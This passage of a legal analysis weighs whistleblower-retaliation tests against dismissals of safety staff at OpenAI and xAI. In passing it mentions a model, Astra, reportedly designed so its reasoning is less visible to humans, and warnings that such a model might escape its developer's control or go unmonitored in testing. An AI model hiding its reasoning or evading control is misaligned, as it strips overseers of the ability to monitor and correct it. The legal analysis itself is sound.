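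| EU Directive | Conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules in listed fields | Presumption of retaliation | Protected if she reasonably believed the AI Act required the evaluation |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Hazardous safety or security conditions | Contributing factor | Not covered, because she does not work for a railway |

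## How the tests would apply to dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Six dismissals at frontier AI companies have led to four public disputes about retaliation, three with OpenAI and one with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each employee says they were dismissed for raising a safety concern, and the company either gives a different reason or has not publicly given one. California law probably did not protect most of what these employees reported, so the causation test would often not have applied. The test would matter more if Congress protected a wider range of reports.

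### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

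The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning less visible to humans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In September, security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly found that their chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had disappearing messages switched on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

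OpenAI wrote of the three safety researchers it fired that an investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It called this a breach of trust and denied that it fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It has not said publicly what they mishandled.

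The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. They deny leaking to *The Information* or giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each has also described a more specific reason for their dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
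|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake |

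### Internal warnings and outside contacts

Whether the law protected the three depends on whom they told. METR and Greenblatt are not among the recipients SB 53 lists. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, said that a disclosure to an outside safety organisation is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be protected. Bullock wrote before the researchers had given their accounts, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

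OpenAI had given METR and Redwood access for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. That would help Korbak argue he followed the rules, but it would not make METR a recipient covered by SB 53.

If Korbak proved that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR, he would show that its public explanation was incomplete, but California law doesn't forbid dismissal for that reason. Balesni's account has the same problem. An easier causation test cannot help either of them unless a protected report also played a part.

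Their internal warnings are more promising. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. The researchers say Balesni had the support of executives and board members for this work. If all three worked in California, their safety duties probably made them covered employees under SB 53. The dangers listed in the law include a model that evades its developer's control.

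The researchers would have difficulty showing that they warned of a specific and substantial danger. A court could treat a general argument for keeping models easy to monitor as advice about research policy. Their warning would be much more likely to qualify if they told a manager that Astra in particular might escape control because nobody could follow its reasoning. The public accounts do not make clear which of these the researchers did.

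Section 1102.5 could also protect employees who report certain broken promises to a manager. The researchers have urged OpenAI to keep its public commitments to embed outside auditors and preserve its ability to monitor its models. If OpenAI made those commitments in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, breaking them would be a violation, and an employee who reported it to a manager would be protected. Reporting a broken promise that OpenAI made only in a blog post or speech would probably not be protected.

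Some of what they wrote cannot support a claim. They sent an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and published it on 8 October, after they had lost their jobs, so it cannot have caused the dismissals. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing development, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), but SB 53 does not protect public posts.

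Staff could have reported concerns to a protected recipient, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Nolan notes that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A researcher who took a qualifying concern to Bonta's office would have had a much better claim than one who took the same concern to Greenblatt.

Wang probably has the weakest claim of the three on this point. The published accounts contain little about any internal warning she gave. She was honest in telling the executive about her own mistake, but in doing so she did not disclose a danger or a violation by the company.

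### What caused the three dismissals

If a court found that at least one internal warning was protected, the pretext test would require the researchers to prove that OpenAI's stated reason was not the true one. They could cite the conflict between Forlini's report that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR and Korbak's statement that the company told him orally that METR was the reason. Such a contradiction is useful evidence, but OpenAI could have had a different reason for dismissing each of the three, so the differences between their accounts do not show that any of the reasons was false.

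The researchers' denial of the leak would be of limited help, because the issue is why OpenAI dismissed them. If managers sincerely but mistakenly believed they had leaked, that would still be a genuine reason. The researchers would need evidence that managers did not believe the accusation or had tolerated similar conduct from others. Records of how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages with outsiders, or who kept access to a mailbox they no longer needed, would be especially useful.

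The three would have a better chance under the contributing-factor test. The leak inquiry began with an article about a model whose reasoning is hard to see, and they had argued inside the company for keeping that reasoning visible. If the security team suspected them because of those arguments, their warnings led to the search that ended in their dismissal. That would be enough for the first step under the reading of causation in *Marano*. But this is conjecture. Security staff may have suspected them because of their known contacts with outside groups or technical evidence that OpenAI has not published.

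OpenAI would then have to prove the same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. In Korbak's case, it would have to show that it would have dismissed someone who dealt with METR and Greenblatt in the same way but had never raised a safety concern internally. In Wang's case, it would have to show how it treats people who open an executive's email after their access should have ended. Her request to IT to remove the access, which she says nobody acted on, would be important evidence.

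If nobody can recover the disappearing messages, neither side can show how sensitive they were. That gap in the evidence hurts the researchers under the pretext test and should hurt OpenAI under the contributing-factor test. But a judge may be reluctant to hold the gap against the company when the employees may have chosen the disappearing-message setting. OpenAI could also argue that using the setting was itself a breach of trust, which would make the contents less important.

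A presumption of retaliation would cover protected warnings made on or after 3 July, 90 days before 1 October. That would probably include most warnings about the Hugging Face break-in. California's version would add little, because it probably does not apply to reports under SB 53 and is easy to rebut. The version that Gitau and colleagues proposed for the federal bill would help the researchers more.

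The choice of test could therefore decide the case, but only if an internal warning qualifies for protection.

### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and it is unclear whether any of the three has brought a legal claim.

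The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. Full answers could show how the company treated comparable employees, and the researchers would need that evidence under any of the tests.

According to the letter, the three shared information with an outside safety group, and the law does not protect that part of their conduct. The letter also describes a warning from two unnamed employees that is much closer to a protected report. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that the two had told OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on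 time.

That warning went to people with authority and described a particular failure. Constantin does not say that either employee was among the three or suffered retaliation. If either was among the three, that person's claim would be considerably stronger than the public accounts suggest. A 90-day presumption would not apply, though, because a warning given months before July was more than 90 days old by October.

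### What colleagues are said to have learned

In their letter, the three wrote that communications about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Wang wrote on X that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

These statements come from people in dispute with the company, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of current staff would be. In a memo to staff, OpenAI praised the researchers' contributions to safety and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Employees could reasonably hesitate to rely on the memo without knowing what their colleagues had done wrong.

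A causation test can address only part of the fear that Wang describes. If the employer had the burden of proof, it would have to explain, at least in a lawsuit, why it dismissed someone who had made a protected report. This would not help someone who is afraid of talking to METR, because no causation test applies to an unprotected disclosure.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the lawsuit. Kim says he was one of xAI's first hires in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot, Grok. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly rejected the safety mechanisms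 he proposed, even though Musk expected the company to test safety properly.

Ba dismissed Kim in September 2025, by Kim's account just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, so its story does not include the company's explanation for the dismissal. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI.

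SB 53 took effect more than three months after the dismissal, so Kim cannot rely on its protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. He has to connect his complaints to a breach of the law. He does this in his lawsuit by alleging that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

xAI can be expected to attack that connection. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reasonably believes that he is disclosing a violation, and a prediction that a company will one day break the law is not obviously a disclosure of one. Kim's claim would be stronger if he had told Ba that Grok was already producing something illegal, or that a planned release would break a named law. The word "guaranteed" seems designed to narrow the gap between a forecast and a violation. Whether it succeeds will probably depend on what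 he said at the time and which laws his lawyers can point to.

The timing could help Kim, although it did not help the German medicines salesman. If Kim planned to tell xAI's leaders about unlawful conduct and Ba dismissed him to stop him, section 1102.5 could apply even though he never gave the presentation, because it also protects people whose employer thinks they will report. Kim would still need to show that the presentation's content was the kind of information the section protects.

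Kim's case looks stronger on causation. On his account, the person who dismissed him had heard and rejected his complaints, so he should have no trouble proving that this person knew about them. The dismissal also came when it would have silenced him. Under the pretext test, these facts would make a prima facie case, but xAI could answer with an ordinary reason, such as poor performance or a clash over management, and Kim would have to prove that reason false.

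Since *Lawson*, California courts must apply the contributing-factor test to claims under section 1102.5. xAI could help Kim's case by arguing that he had been too insistent or had slowed product releases, because his insistence on safety was the alleged report. To prove the same-action defence, xAI would need a reason for dismissing him that does not depend on his complaints, preferably one recorded before the presentation was scheduled.

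Kim also claims wrongful discharge, for which he has to prove causation himself. On the same evidence, one jury could find for him on retaliation but against him on wrongful discharge. If his case reaches a jury that answers both questions separately, it could provide a rare direct comparison of the two burdens of proof.

California's 90-day presumption was already in force when xAI dismissed him. It would help him if he complained of a violation between June and September 2025 and also sued under section 98.6, but it would add little to the contributing-factor test he can already use.

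If Ba had dismissed Kim in January 2026 after similar complaints, Kim might have been in a much better position. SB 53 includes help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks, and LawAI counted xAI as a frontier developer. If Kim's job included managing such risks, he could have argued that he had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, and he would not have had to show that xAI would break any law.

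### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says that he wrote a memo the year before, warning that the company's security was too weak to protect its secrets from foreign governments, and that he shared it with board members. The official reason for his dismissal was a leak. According to Free Press Journal, he answered that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

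According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner claims OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. Employees in these disputes rarely have such a statement from their employer. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

If OpenAI made that remark and meant it, the memo was a but-for cause, because without it he would only have received a warning for sharing the document. Assuming the law protected the memo, he should then win under both a but-for rule and the contributing-factor test. He could still have trouble with a judge who applied the pretext test literally, because by his own account the shared document was one of OpenAI's true reasons.

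The choice of test matters more if a jury doubts that anyone made the remark. Suppose, for illustration, that if someone made it, the memo was certainly decisive, and that if nobody did, there is still a 40 per cent chance that the memo played some part and a 20 per cent chance that it was decisive. The table uses the same thresholds as before.

| Chance that someone made the remark | Memo played some part | Memo was decisive | But-for rule | Contributing-factor test |
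|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 28% | Employer wins | Employer wins at the first step |
| 30% | 58% | 44% | Employer wins | Employee wins |
| 50% | 70% | 60% | Employee wins | Employee wins |

With these assumptions, the two tests give different results when the jury thinks there is between about a 17 and 38 per cent chance that someone made the remark. A written note of the meeting could therefore help him more than a better causation rule.

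OpenAI may also have had a comparison that helped its case. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time. If Izmailov had written no such memo and had shared similarly sensitive material, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI would have fired someone for such a leak regardless of the memo. If his alleged leak was more serious, the comparison would prove little.

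This assumes that the law protected the memo, which is doubtful. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and weak security at a private company does not necessarily break the law. To use section 1102.5, he would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the lapses he described violated a statute or regulation. Without that, even a recording of the alleged remark might not have given him a retaliation claim.

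A 90-day presumption of retaliation would not have made much difference either, because he wrote the memo in 2023 and OpenAI dismissed him in April, probably more than 90 days later. A presumption without a time limit, like the EU's, would have helped him more, but only if his memo had reported a breach that the EU directive covers.

### The executive who opposed AI erotica

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to the American radio station KFGO's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

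She objected internally, so she may well have told someone California law accepts as a recipient. The obstacle is the subject of her objection, because erotica is not among SB 53's catastrophic dangers, and section 1102.5 would cover her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the plan was unlawful. Telling a manager that the product would break a particular law by exposing children to erotic material might qualify, but arguing only that it was unwise or harmful to users probably would not.

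If her objection was protected, it would be easier than in the other OpenAI cases to consider what the company would have done without it, because the company's reason for dismissing her is unrelated to the objection. In the other cases, the alleged misconduct consists largely of sharing information, so it is closely connected to the employee's work on safety.

Under the pretext test, the executive would have to prove that her alleged discrimination was not OpenAI's real reason for dismissing her. Proving that she had not discriminated would help but might not be enough, since the company could have believed the accusation in good faith. Under the contributing-factor test, she would first have to link her objection to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed an executive who faced the same accusation but had supported the product. Its case would be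 much stronger if its investigation began before she objected and other managers had received similar penalties. A brief inquiry that started soon after she objected would be weak evidence.

If a colleague complained of discrimination, OpenAI had a legal duty to take the complaint seriously, and the colleague was also protected against retaliation. A demanding same-action defence would put the company at risk of claims from both the dismissed employee and the colleague if its evidence was finely balanced. Supporters of the contributing-factor test have to accept that risk in cases like this one, because the test does not lower the standard for employers who act on another employee's complaint.

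A presumption would matter only if the OpenAI employee had raised a protected objection in the 90 days before her dismissal. California's version would then require OpenAI to state the reason it has already given publicly.

### The four disputes under the federal bill

None of the employees could rely on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because Congress has not passed it. The table shows how the bill would apply to their cases if it had been in force and each employee could prove the account above. The causation test matters more or less depending on what the law protects.

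| Dispute | Protected by the California law in force at the time? | Protected by the federal bill? | When the causation test would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Outside contacts no; internal warnings possibly | Internal warnings possibly | If an internal warning qualifies and helped to start the leak inquiry |
| Kim | Only if he reported a breach of law or was about to | Probably | If xAI has a plausible reason unrelated to his complaints |
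| Aschenbrenner | Doubtful | Probably, as a report of a security flaw | If a jury doubts the remark about the memo |
| Executive at OpenAI | Only if she reasonably believed the plan was unlawful | Doubtful | If the evidence of discrimination was weak |

The bill would help Aschenbrenner most clearly, because it specifically covers security flaws. It could also help Kim, who says he complained repeatedly and that his supervisor rejected his proposals. Kim would need to show a failure to respond to a danger, and he could argue that those rejections were such a failure. If that argument succeeded, both men would have a protected report, and the dispute would then be about causation.

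The bill would not solve the main problem for the three researchers, because the dispute is mostly about contacts outside the company. Congress could protect disclosures to an outside evaluator engaged by the developer, as long as they concern the subject of that engagement. This would cover much of what Korbak says he told METR, and it would answer part of Bullock's objection, because the company would have chosen the recipient. The rule would be harder to apply to the chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI had also given his employer access, but only for six days, and a court would have to decide whether anything the researchers told him was part of that work.
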